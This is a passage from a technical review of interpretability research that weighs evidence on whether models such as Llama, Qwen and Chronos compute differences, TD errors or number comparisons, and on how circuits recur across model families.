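| Features switched off | 1, in layer 34 | 4, from layer 40 on | 1, in layer 64 |
| Effect | Lower scores in the game | Worse predictions of moves | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

Switching off the features least correlated with TD errors had little or no effect in the first two tasks. Holding the layer 34 feature at −10 also made later features correlate less with both TD errors and action values.

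The graph walk chose among four neighbours at random, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. An accuracy of 18.9% therefore means Llama still named a valid neighbour about 76% of the time, compared with 97% before. The correlation with TD errors also recovered quickly in later layers, so the model may have other ways to produce this signal.

In the game and the grid world, successive states are too far apart for a strict previous-token head to connect them. Demircan and colleagues also averaged the TD errors they used for comparison over more than one pair of states. They used the last four moves in the game, because this fitted Llama's behaviour and activations well, and the whole history in the other tasks. They did not trace which heads or MLPs produce the features, so they did not locate a subtraction.

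### Do the features encode a difference, reward or surprise?

A feature could correlate with TD errors because it responds to high rewards or unexpected events. The two-step game can separate these possibilities. Suppose Llama has learned that left leads to an apple worth 9 points and right leads to an orange worth 6:

| Event | Reward | Surprise | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple pays 9, as expected | 9 | Low | 0 |
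| The apple pays 6 | 6 | High | −3 |
| The orange pays 9 | 9 | High | +3 |
| Right leads to the apple | 0 | High | +2.97 |

Demircan and colleagues included games in which the rewards or the effects of the first choice changed halfway through. In example runs, the layer 34 feature jumped together with the TD error after both kinds of change. Changes to the effects of the first choice are especially useful for distinguishing the TD error from reward, because that choice never earns a reward directly. But the feature's correlation with the TD error is 0.58, so the TD error accounts for only about a third of the feature's variance. The paper doesn't give a separate correlation for first choices, which would help to rule out reward as an explanation.

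A model could plausibly track rewards instead of temporal-difference errors. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) found some attention heads in Qwen3-32B that attended more to earlier high-reward responses and others that attended more to low-reward ones. These heads could track rewards without computing how they differ from an expected value.

In the grid world, the features also correlated strongly with the errors of a learner that uses only immediate rewards, although the ordinary TD errors fitted better in most layers. Both kinds of error shrink as the agent learns, so a feature that simply fades as the prompt becomes more predictable would correlate with both.

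The graph walk has no rewards, so reward cannot explain its results. Demircan and colleagues compared the TD errors with surprise, which they calculated from how often each word had followed the current one. The best features reached a correlation of 0.60 with the TD errors but only 0.18 with surprise. This looks like strong evidence for a difference, but the two signals also differ in another way. For a word j, the TD error is

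δ_j = (1 if s is j, otherwise 0) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

where M(s, j) is the expected number of visits to j starting from s, with later visits discounted. Until the estimates of M settle, the first term can dominate. A feature that only recognises the word j would then correlate with the TD error for j, but not with the surprise signal, which has no such term. A fairer comparison would first remove the part of each signal that the current word predicts.

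The interventions show that the features matter, but not what they encode. Low-correlation features are a weak control, as were the random heads in Lan and colleagues' study. Setting a feature to zero may also not represent "no error". If the feature represents negative errors as activity below its usual level, zero would represent a large negative error.

A better test would check the direction of the effect. In the two-step game, raising a TD feature after a choice should make Llama more likely to repeat that choice, and lowering it should make Llama less likely to. A researcher could also add 2 points to every payoff. Once Llama had learned the new payoffs, the values before and after each move would rise by about the same amount, so the TD error would barely change, while a feature for reward or value should increase.

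### Induction as an explanation for the graph walk

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for a similar task. The prompts given to Llama 3.1-8B were random walks through 16 words arranged in a 4 × 4 grid. Induction heads can solve this task because any word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt is a valid neighbour.

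The model gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Removing the four strongest induction heads reduced this to about 60%, and removing the two strongest previous-token heads reduced it to just below 60%. Removing 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

The walk also shapes the model's internal representations so that neighbouring words end up close together. Arditi reproduced this pattern by giving each word a random vector and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. Previous-token heads could have the same effect, because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour. These heads would add the contents of adjacent positions rather than subtract them.

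The same mechanism could make Llama's representations resemble the expected visits in Demircan and colleagues' study. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each word to each other word, the expected visits are

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

Adding the average of the neighbours to each word multiplies the word vectors by I + T, which is close to the first two terms. Demircan and colleagues found that Llama's features matched M better than T, with correlations of up to 0.62 for M and 0.49 for T, and took this as evidence for temporal-difference learning. But T alone leaves out the current word, so I + T would be a better comparison. Arditi did not test the 70B model or its TD features, so those features could still play a role in that model.

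*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that induction is only part of the explanation. The researchers mixed walks through a grid and a ring of the same 16 words, and found that Llama 3.1-8B represented the two structures in separate directions. They also copied the model's state at the last word of a walk on one graph into a walk on the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the first graph's neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed each other in the second walk. But the first walk could have contained those pairs, so induction could already have put them into the copied state.

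Neither study tests whether the model learns the structure from TD errors. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also favours an explanation based on induction heads. Its proposed circuit also includes heads that identify the current context from longer chains of preceding tokens, which lets the model handle sequences where the same word is followed by different words in different contexts.

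### Changes in the chance of success between paragraphs

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for TD errors in Qwen models solving maths problems. After each paragraph of an answer, they sampled several continuations and took the share that reached the correct result as the value. There is no reward before the end and γ is almost 1, so the TD error is the change in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. A paragraph that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 has an error of +0.5.

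They trained probes to predict these errors from the model's average activations over each paragraph, and a small share of the entries in the hidden state was enough. They call these entries dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. For example, entry 1517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found an important step and dropped when it made a mistake. In the 7B model, the correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.281 across layers, counting only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

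This correlation could arise without any subtraction, because a value that has just risen tends to be high. If successive values have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with each other, the current value correlates with its latest change at

√((1 − ρ)/2)

With ρ = 0.84, this is 0.28, so a probe that read only the current chance of success could match the reported average.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choices. But all four candidates continue from the same point, so ranking them by value or by change in value gives the same order. The improvement therefore doesn't show which of the two the probe measures.

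Another experiment tested whether the dopamine neurons depend on value neurons, the entries that predict value. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers shifted the peaks and troughs of entry 1517, while removing random entries had little effect. This would fit a circuit that computes errors from values, but general damage could also explain it. In the 7B model, removing 1% of the value neurons in a single layer reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary.

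Comparing paragraphs that start with different chances of success but end with the same one would distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that encode the TD error. If one paragraph raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.6 and another lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, a value neuron should respond equally to both, while a TD error neuron should be more active for the first.

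## Change-detection features in the forecasting model Chronos

In Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon, it is also hard to tell whether features respond to a rise in value or to a high value. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, found 1,024 features in a middle layer that seem to respond when a series jumps to a higher level, and concluded that detecting abrupt changes is central to the model's forecasts. Some part of Chronos must compare values at different positions if these features respond to the jump itself, but not if they respond to the higher level.

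### How Chronos turns numbers into tokens

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) tested whether an almost unchanged language-model architecture could forecast time series. Their model, Chronos, divides every value by the average absolute value of the series so far, then rounds the result to one of about 4,094 evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15. Each bin is a token. The model predicts the next token, converts it back into a number and continues from there. Repeating this with random sampling gives several possible futures.

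Each value takes up one token, so neighbouring values are at adjacent positions. Small differences between them can be lost because each bin is about 0.0073 wide after scaling. For a series with values near 400, that is about 3 units, so 403 and 405 can become the same token. Training also treats the bins as unrelated categories, so Chronos has to learn which tokens stand for nearby values, as the orbit model does with its 7,000 coordinate tokens.

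Mishra studied the largest version of Chronos, a 710-million-parameter model with the T5 architecture. A 24-layer encoder processes the known part of the series, and a 24-layer decoder generates the forecast. Unlike the language models in earlier sections, the encoder lets each position attend to both earlier and later values. A feature that is active at a jump could therefore come from comparing a value with the next one instead of the previous one. Ansari and colleagues also trained a version based on GPT-2, in which positions can't attend to later values. That version would be simpler to search for a differencing circuit as defined here.

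### The features and their effects

Mishra trained sparse autoencoders at six points in Chronos: three encoder layers, two decoder layers and the output of one layer's attention from decoder to encoder. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features and keeps only the 64 most active ones at each position. Mishra then ran the model on synthetic series with known properties, such as trends and sudden shifts, and labelled each feature with the property that correlated best with its activity, unless the correlation was weak.

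The table gives some of the counts for the encoder, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

| Label | Block 5 | Block 11 | Block 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift up | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 |
| Level shift down | 46 | Under 10 | 210 |
| Trend up | 48 | 220 | 228 |
| Trend down | 11 | 16 | 89 |
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 |
| Share of features with any label | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |

To measure how much the features matter, Mishra set one feature at a time to zero, rebuilt the hidden state from the others and let Chronos continue with the rebuilt state. The test data were measurements from electricity transformers. The error measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole range of forecasts with the actual outcome y:

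CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over these draws. Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives equal chances to 90 and 94 and the outcome is 92, the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

All 392 single-feature ablations increased the CRPS. Mishra also removed features cumulatively, from one up to 64, and up to 200 in a larger test of the last block.

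| Encoder block | Features tested singly | Median increase | Largest increase | CRPS, first feature removed | CRPS, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 | 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 | 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 | 3.58 |

Block 11 has the largest single effect and the steepest rise. Because "level shift up" is also its most common label, Mishra describes this layer as a hub for detecting change.

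### A jump or a high level?

The labels can't support this description, because a jump also changes the level. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, give a typical formula for a synthetic level shift:

x_t = noise + Δ if t ≥ τ, and x_t = noise otherwise

The series stays near zero until time τ, then stays near Δ. Its first difference is large only at τ, while its level remains high for the rest of the series. Which kind of feature gets the label depends on which positions the researcher marks as the shift, and Mishra doesn't specify them. Suppose a series has 512 values and jumps halfway. If the researcher marks every position after the jump, a feature that tracks the level correlates almost perfectly with the marks, while a feature that is active only at the jump has a correlation of about 0.04 and would probably get no label. If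 the researcher marks only the jump, the correlations are reversed.

Block 11 has 1,024 features for upward shifts but fewer than ten for downward ones, though a layer that measured changes in general should represent both. The imbalance suggests that the label partly reflects something else, but it doesn't show what. These features also aren't concentrated in the middle of the encoder, since the last block has slightly more of them.

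It isn't enough to compare a constant series of 100s with a constant series of 300s. Chronos divides each by its own average, so both turn into the same tokens. The different levels have to occur in one series. For example, a staircase could stay at 100, 200, 300, 200 and 100 for 100 positions each:

| Place in the series | Value | Step | Feature for level | Feature for rises | Feature that stays on after a rise |
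|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rise | 200 | +100 | Medium | On | On |
| Flat stretch after it | 200 | 0 | Medium | Off | On |
| Second rise | 300 | +100 | High | On | On |
| Flat stretch after it | 300 | 0 | High | Off | On |
| First fall | 200 | −100 | Medium | Off | Off |
| Flat stretch after it | 200 | 0 | Medium | Off | Off |

The two flat stretches at 200 are the most useful part because they have the same level but different histories. The two rises test for subtraction, since a feature that responds only to the pair 100 and 200 would not activate on the rise from 200 to 300. Moving the steps to other times would rule out features that respond to position in the series.

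Chronos may not need the size of a jump to forecast what comes after it. If a series moves permanently from 100 to 300, the best forecast is 300, whatever the earlier level was. Features for the current level would be enough, and removing them would make the forecasts much worse. Continuing a straight line, however, requires the slope. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the newer Chronos-2 forecast straight lines and staircases well but struggled with exponential growth. Chronos-2 must get the slope somehow, but it could do so by comparing distant points instead of adjacent ones.

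### Why every ablation increased the error

The ablation results have a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on what the features represent. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly. Mishra compared the forecast from the rebuilt state, minus one feature, with the forecast from the original state. The measured increase therefore has two parts:

increase = cost of rebuilding the state + effect of removing the feature

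The first part is the same for every feature in a layer. If it is large, every ablation will seem harmful, even removing a feature that is never active.

The larger test of block 23 fits this explanation closely. The 200 features had a mean effect of 2.37 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and it would be surprising if 200 features mattered almost equally. If removing each one added 2.37 to the error, removing all 200 should raise the error far more than removing one, but the CRPS went from 3.59 to 3.58. Nearly all of the 2.37 probably comes from rebuilding the state. The unmodified model would then have a CRPS of about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22.

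The accuracy lost in rebuilding the state could also explain why the starting scores in the table differ so much between layers. The unmodified model is the same for every layer, but each layer has its own autoencoder, and some may be more accurate than others. The first feature removed may also matter more in some layers. A score for the rebuilt state with all its features in place would separate these two effects, but Mishra does not report one.

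Rebuilding can't explain the largest effects, such as 38.61 at block 11, but these may not hold up in larger tests. The largest effect at block 23 was 11.65 in the smaller test and 2.44 in the larger one, which used four times as many stretches of data and twice as many sampled forecasts. Mishra ranked features by the length of their directions in the autoencoder's output weights. If both tests used this ranking, the larger one included all 64 features from the smaller one, so the effect of 11.65 did not hold up. The effect of 38.61 also comes from a test of the smaller size.

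It is also higher than the total CRPS of 25.32 after Mishra removed 64 features together. The same mismatch occurs at blocks 5 and 23. Removing other features could have compensated for the loss of the most important one, but unstable measurements are at least as likely an explanation. In the smaller tests, Mishra drew only four forecasts for each of 256 stretches of data. Chronos can predict values up to 15 times the average size of the values in the series, so a few extreme forecasts could dominate the average.

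The rise from 2.61 to 25.32 at block 11 is the best evidence that some of these features matter, since both scores include the error from rebuilding. But it doesn't show that change detection matters, because Mishra selected the features by the length of their directions, not by their labels, and gives no label for the one with the largest effect. A random choice of 64 features from this layer would include only about eight labelled "level shift up". Removing all 1,024 features with that label, and separately an equally active set with other labels, would test directly whether change detection matters.

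By contrast, the improvement at block 23 may be noise. Mishra suggests that removing features there helped the model adapt to the transformer data, but the CRPS fell by 0.89 in the smaller test and by only 0.01 in the larger one.

### Other studies of forecasting models

*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) avoids the problem with rebuilding by comparing the rebuilt state with and without a feature. It also proposes subtracting the feature's direction from the original state to test whether an effect depends on the autoencoder. The paper studies PatchTST, a smaller forecasting transformer that reads a series in overlapping patches.

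Two of Liu and Xie's features tracked the steepness of a patch regardless of its direction, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72, though they picked these examples for their high correlations. Steepness is closer to a difference than a level shift is. On three datasets, removing features of this kind changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing features that were about equally active but less correlated with the shape of the series. But each patch is a single token containing many neighbouring values, so the model can compute a slope within that token without an attention head that brings in a value from another position.

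Pandey and colleagues trained linear probes on Chronos and MOMENT, another pretrained forecasting model. The probes recovered the properties of level shifts and trends with low error, typically from the second layer on, while information about when a change happened became clearer in deeper layers. This fits poorly with a hub for level shifts in the middle of the encoder, although probes and autoencoder features measure different things. The probes also can't show whether the model represents the change itself or only the levels, because they read an average over all positions. A probe could detect from that average that some values were near zero and others near Δ even if no component had compared them.

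The same ambiguity affects experiments that change a model's forecasts. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's typical activations on rising series and on constant ones. Adding this difference to Chronos's activations on a constant series made it forecast a rise. This is good evidence that the activations influence the forecast, but the team added a separate vector at each position. Those vectors could represent a slope, or low values early in the series and high values later. In MOMENT, the first and last patches were enough to distinguish rising from falling trends, which also fits a model that represents levels.

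Wiliński and colleagues also found that the large Chronos encoder contains groups of layers with very similar representations, so block 11 may not be special among its neighbours. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed whole layers from five forecasting models, including a smaller Chronos, and found that the middle layers mattered least. This seems to contradict Mishra's result, but removing a layer takes away only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while removing features from the stream at block 11 also takes away information that earlier layers put there. Block 11 could therefore hold essential information without computing any of it. Much of the Chronos evidence from Bao and colleagues also concerns the decoder, not the encoder.

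They found that Chronos often forecasts by copying earlier stretches of the series. Of the 144 heads they tested, 12 met their criteria for induction heads on random tokens repeated four times, and removing a single sharply focused head could break the copying. Copying values doesn't require computing differences. Testing Chronos on series whose steps repeat but whose values don't, like the ones Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama, would show whether it can also match steps, provided the steps are large enough that rounding doesn't erase them.

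## Number comparison across model families

Copying heads appear in both Chronos and language models. It is harder to tell whether number-comparison circuits also recur, because studies tend to use different tasks and methods. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, addressed this by giving six language models from three families the same task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

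Comparing two numbers requires less than computing their difference. To answer "Is 1923 > 1987?", a model needs only the sign of 1923 − 1987, not the value −64, and it can find the sign by comparing the numbers digit by digit until two digits differ. The numbers also don't have to be adjacent, since a paragraph of text between them wouldn't change the answer. The model can compare them at the end of the prompt, when it answers, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues propose that Llama computes a step at each number as it processes the series.

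### One prompt, six models

The test set contained 1,000 prompts of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" with random four-digit numbers. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word ("Yes" or "No") a higher logit than the wrong one. All six models scored at least 98%. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1000 to 9999, comparing only the leading digits and guessing on ties would give about 94%, so the models must also use later digits.

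For activation patching, Bhardia and colleagues paired each prompt whose answer is "Yes" with a copy in which the numbers were swapped. They copied one head's output at the last position from the "Yes" run into the "No" run. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the "Yes" run's logit.

In Qwen2.5-3b, the first model studied, heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08. The same two heads scored highest for two-digit and eight-digit numbers. The team then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the two main directions, each head's outputs formed separate groups for "Yes" and "No" prompts. In the residual stream, the groups overlapped at the input to layer 24 but were separate at the input to layer 25. Adding the separating direction to a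 head's output shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added, and often flipped the answer.

Path patching showed that head 12 in layer 20 feeds heads 5 and 7 in layer 24. Head 5 contributes most to a layer 30 neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 7 to a layer 31 neuron that promotes "No".

The table compares the six models. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last column gives the share of layers completed when PCA separates the two answers.

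| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Score | Next head's score | Answers separate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Qwen3-4b | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 41% |
| Gemma2-9b-instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 43% (partly) |

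Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a highly consistent circuit, while Llama and Gemma have qualitatively different ones. In these two models, the answer is already visible before the layer with the strongest head, so the researchers think that head amplifies a signal that many earlier components produce together.

The Qwen models agree most closely at the level of single layers. In all four, the answers separate right after the layer that contains the strongest head, about two thirds of the way through. The evidence for how these heads connect to other components is less consistent. The strongest connection between heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3b, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7b and 0.02 in Qwen3-4b. The paper lists "Yes" and "No" neurons for only the two smallest models. In Qwen3-1.7b, the head that contributes most to the "No" neuron is neither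 of the two that patching had identified.

### How different are Llama and Gemma?

Gemma's scores support the idea of a spread-out computation, because its best head scores only 0.08 and several others come close. Llama's scores do not support it, because its strongest head scores 2.6 times as much as the next one, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models. Five of Llama's seven strongest heads are also in layers 13 to 15. Llama may therefore have a fairly compact circuit that sits earlier than Qwen's. Path patching could have tested this, but Bhardia and colleagues used it only on the Qwen models because they saw no clear set of target heads in Gemma or Llama.

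The evidence that the answer appears earlier in Llama and Gemma comes from PCA, which can miss information. If the state at the last position varies mostly with the digits of the two numbers, the difference between "Yes" and "No" may lie in a third or fourth principal component that the plots leave out. A linear probe trained on each layer would give a fairer comparison. For Qwen2.5-3b, patching the residual stream at the last position also identified layer 24, which independently supports the PCA result.

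It is also unclear what the separated groups represent. In every prompt, the question is whether the first number is greater, so "the first number is greater" is true exactly when "the answer is Yes" is true. Prompts such as "Is 1923 < 1987?" would distinguish the two. If the early signal in Llama encodes the relation between the numbers and the later signal in Qwen encodes the answer, the study compared two stages of what could be the same algorithm.

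Tokenization may explain part of the difference. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Llama 3's splits 1923 into 192 and 3, so the first tokens of two random numbers almost always determine which number is larger. A model with fewer tokens to combine could finish the comparison earlier. But Gemma 2 also uses single-digit tokens and still differs from Qwen, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

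The study includes only one Llama model and one Gemma model, both instruction-tuned. They are also the largest models in the study, although Qwen2.5-7b is nearly as large as the Llama model and still follows the Qwen pattern. The results show that equally accurate models can have different internal layouts, but two models are not enough to attribute the difference to model family.

### Greater-than with years

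In an older version of the task, a sentence gives 1732 as the year a war began and stops after 17, the first two digits of the year it ended. Any ending above 32 is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises the known circuit in GPT-2 small. Attention heads carry the 32 to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 promote all endings above 32 and suppress the rest. This is even less like computing a difference, because the prompt contains only one number to compare against and the model could store a separate list of valid endings for each start year.

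Xu ran 500 prompts of this kind on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, and each model got 99.6% right. In each model, Xu removed the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to the start year, and separately removed the previous-token heads.

| Model | Accuracy lost without the five heads | Accuracy lost without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 69 points | 0 |
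| OLMo 1B | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points |

Removing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any model. OLMo's heads matter more than its accuracy suggests. Without them, the average lead of valid years over invalid ones fell from 5.0 logits to about 3.0.

Xu concludes that OLMoE builds the comparison on top of its previous-token heads, but the evidence for this is weak on this task. The gap between 4.6 and 6.0 points is 7 of the 500 prompts, and the previous-token group has eight heads while the other has five. Measured in logits, the five heads matter slightly more than the eight. The results show more clearly that a small group of heads is essential in Pythia but not in the other two models.

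### Same algorithm, same components or same depth

Two models can share a circuit in three senses. They can follow the same algorithm, use the same kind of component for each step, or carry out the steps at the same relative depth. Agreement in one sense doesn't guarantee agreement in the others.

An algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. They studied indirect object identification in most detail. In this task, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

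In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head replaced the model's main successor head late in training. To check whether the algorithm stayed the same despite these changes, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. These shares were stable throughout training and generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Among other differences between sizes, only the smallest of these models did not use heads that detect duplicate tokens.

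These models all belong to one family and were trained on the same data. Xu found less agreement across families on the same task. The most damaging group of heads to remove was the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B (82 points), the S-inhibition heads in OLMo (32 points) and the name movers in OLMoE (18 points). In Pythia 1B, removing the supposed name movers raised accuracy by 7 points.

This last result seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers central in Pythia, but the two studies selected heads differently. Xu chose heads by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues counted only those whose removal also hurt performance. Some of the disagreement between Xu's models may therefore come from heads that attend like name movers but do something else.

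Recurrence of components is easiest to show within one model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification and for a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads in each circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. Between these steps, indirect object identification uses heads that mark what not to copy, while the colour task uses heads that gather information about what to copy.

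The overlap could mean that these heads are useful for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this possibility with six tasks and five newer models. For circuits found with a standard attribution method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing the circuits of other tasks, including unrelated ones. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with a gap of 29.4 points, but most of their neurons differed from one example to the next.

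Changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (1 means identical), while circuits found by two methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Comparing circuits from separate studies is therefore risky even when the task is the same.

This criticism applies only partly to Merullo and colleagues. Much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found came from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, while Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. They also tested what the shared heads do. GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right, and the heads that mark what not to copy were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the team adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to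 93.7%, and later heads responded as the name circuit predicts. This is good evidence that the shared heads play the same role in both tasks.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Early attention layers served most of the tasks, while later layers contained circuits that served only narrow groups of related tasks. Finding the same early previous-token head in a number task and a language task is therefore weak evidence that the two tasks share a way of comparing.

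Retraining a model from a different random start shows how much relative depth varies by chance. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 model configurations, with up to 50 training runs each, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. When they searched all layers, most heads' best matches were at the same depth, though the best matches for middle-layer heads were more often in neighbouring layers.

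Many of the circuits for numbers also seem to be in the middle layers. We should expect some variation in these layers even between two copies of one model, so a shift of a layer or two between families means little. The gap between 41% and 64–69% in the comparison study is probably too large to be this kind of variation, although the copies were much smaller than the models in that study.

Bali and colleagues' method compares only attention patterns, so it could treat a head that copies the previous number as a perfect match for one that subtracts it.

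Two models can represent the same information at different depths. *What, Where, and How* found information about the structure of computer code in early layers of a DeepSeek model and in late layers of a Qwen model. Relative depth also depends on which event a researcher measures. In the comparison study, Gemma's strongest head is about 60% of the way through the model, close to the position in Qwen, but Gemma's answers start to separate much earlier.

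Comparing the order in which operations happen may be more useful. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on a retrieval task. The input contains pairs of symbols that form a chain, such as C D, B C and A B, mixed with pairs from other chains. Given A, the model must follow the chain through B and C to D.

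In all three models, the first useful head linked the two symbols of each pair, so that later heads could find the second symbol by looking for the first. The circuits differed greatly after that. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough. All three models solved the task with little error.

Models could likewise share only part of a differencing circuit. They might all begin by bringing neighbouring numbers together, while only some go on to subtract them.

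### Different circuits for different prompts

The comparison between families also assumes that each model has one circuit for the task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that a single model can use different circuits for different versions of a prompt. They traced a circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that cause each head to attend where it does.

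For indirect object identification prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, the circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups according to whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups according to the wording.

The groups in GPT-2 share important heads, but these heads receive different information in each group. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9 in layer 9 uses this mark to find the name. When the correct name comes first, the mark would point to the wrong name, and the same head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The signals that reach this head in the two cases point in partly opposite directions. The descriptions of what these signals mean are less certain, since a language model wrote and scored them.

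The team found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used the same components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. So different prompts can use the same head even when the computation that controls it differs.

However, different circuits can perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varying only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But connections found for one group of words also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with new words of the same frequency also gave a different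 circuit each time.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search procedure picks one of many equivalent circuits. To check their tests, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected two mechanisms in these models, so the negative result for word frequency is unlikely to come from a lack of sensitivity.

The two studies are compatible because changing the order of the names changes which cues identify the answer, while changing word frequency leaves the task the same. But Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit found for one name order also works for the other. The opposing signals at one head suggest a real difference in GPT-2, but the meaning of the groups in Pythia is less clear.

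It is unclear whether the contrast between Qwen and Llama on number comparison would hold for other prompts. The prompt "Which is larger, 1923 or 1987?" requires the same comparison but a different kind of answer. If changing the wording changed Qwen's circuit as much as switching to Llama does, the contrast would reflect the prompt more than the model family.

### What a search for differencing circuits would have to measure

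A cross-model search would need a test that separates the step from its direction, which number comparison cannot do. The output swaps suggested earlier for counting series could do this if the other series also differed in direction. In the series 458, 450, 442, the next number is 434, and swapping one component's output at 442 would change the prediction as follows:

| The component carries | Output taken from 425, 417, 409 | Output taken from 451, 450, 449 | Output taken from 444, 450, 456 |
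|---|---|---|---|
| The step | 434 | 441 | 448 |
| Only the direction | 434 | 434 | 450 |
| The previous number | 467 | 434 | 434 |

The second row assumes that the model gets the step size, 8, from another component. The test measures predicted numbers rather than directions in activation space, so its results can be compared between models of different widths. It should include only models that can continue the series correctly. Some of these should come from different families but split numbers into tokens the same way, so that an effect of tokenization isn't mistaken for a family difference.

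To compare components, the search would have to identify the head that brings 450 to the position of 442 and find where the minus sign arises. Removing either should reduce the effect of the swaps in the table. Researchers should record the change in logits as well as the number of wrong answers, since OLMo's heads for comparing years hardly affected its accuracy.

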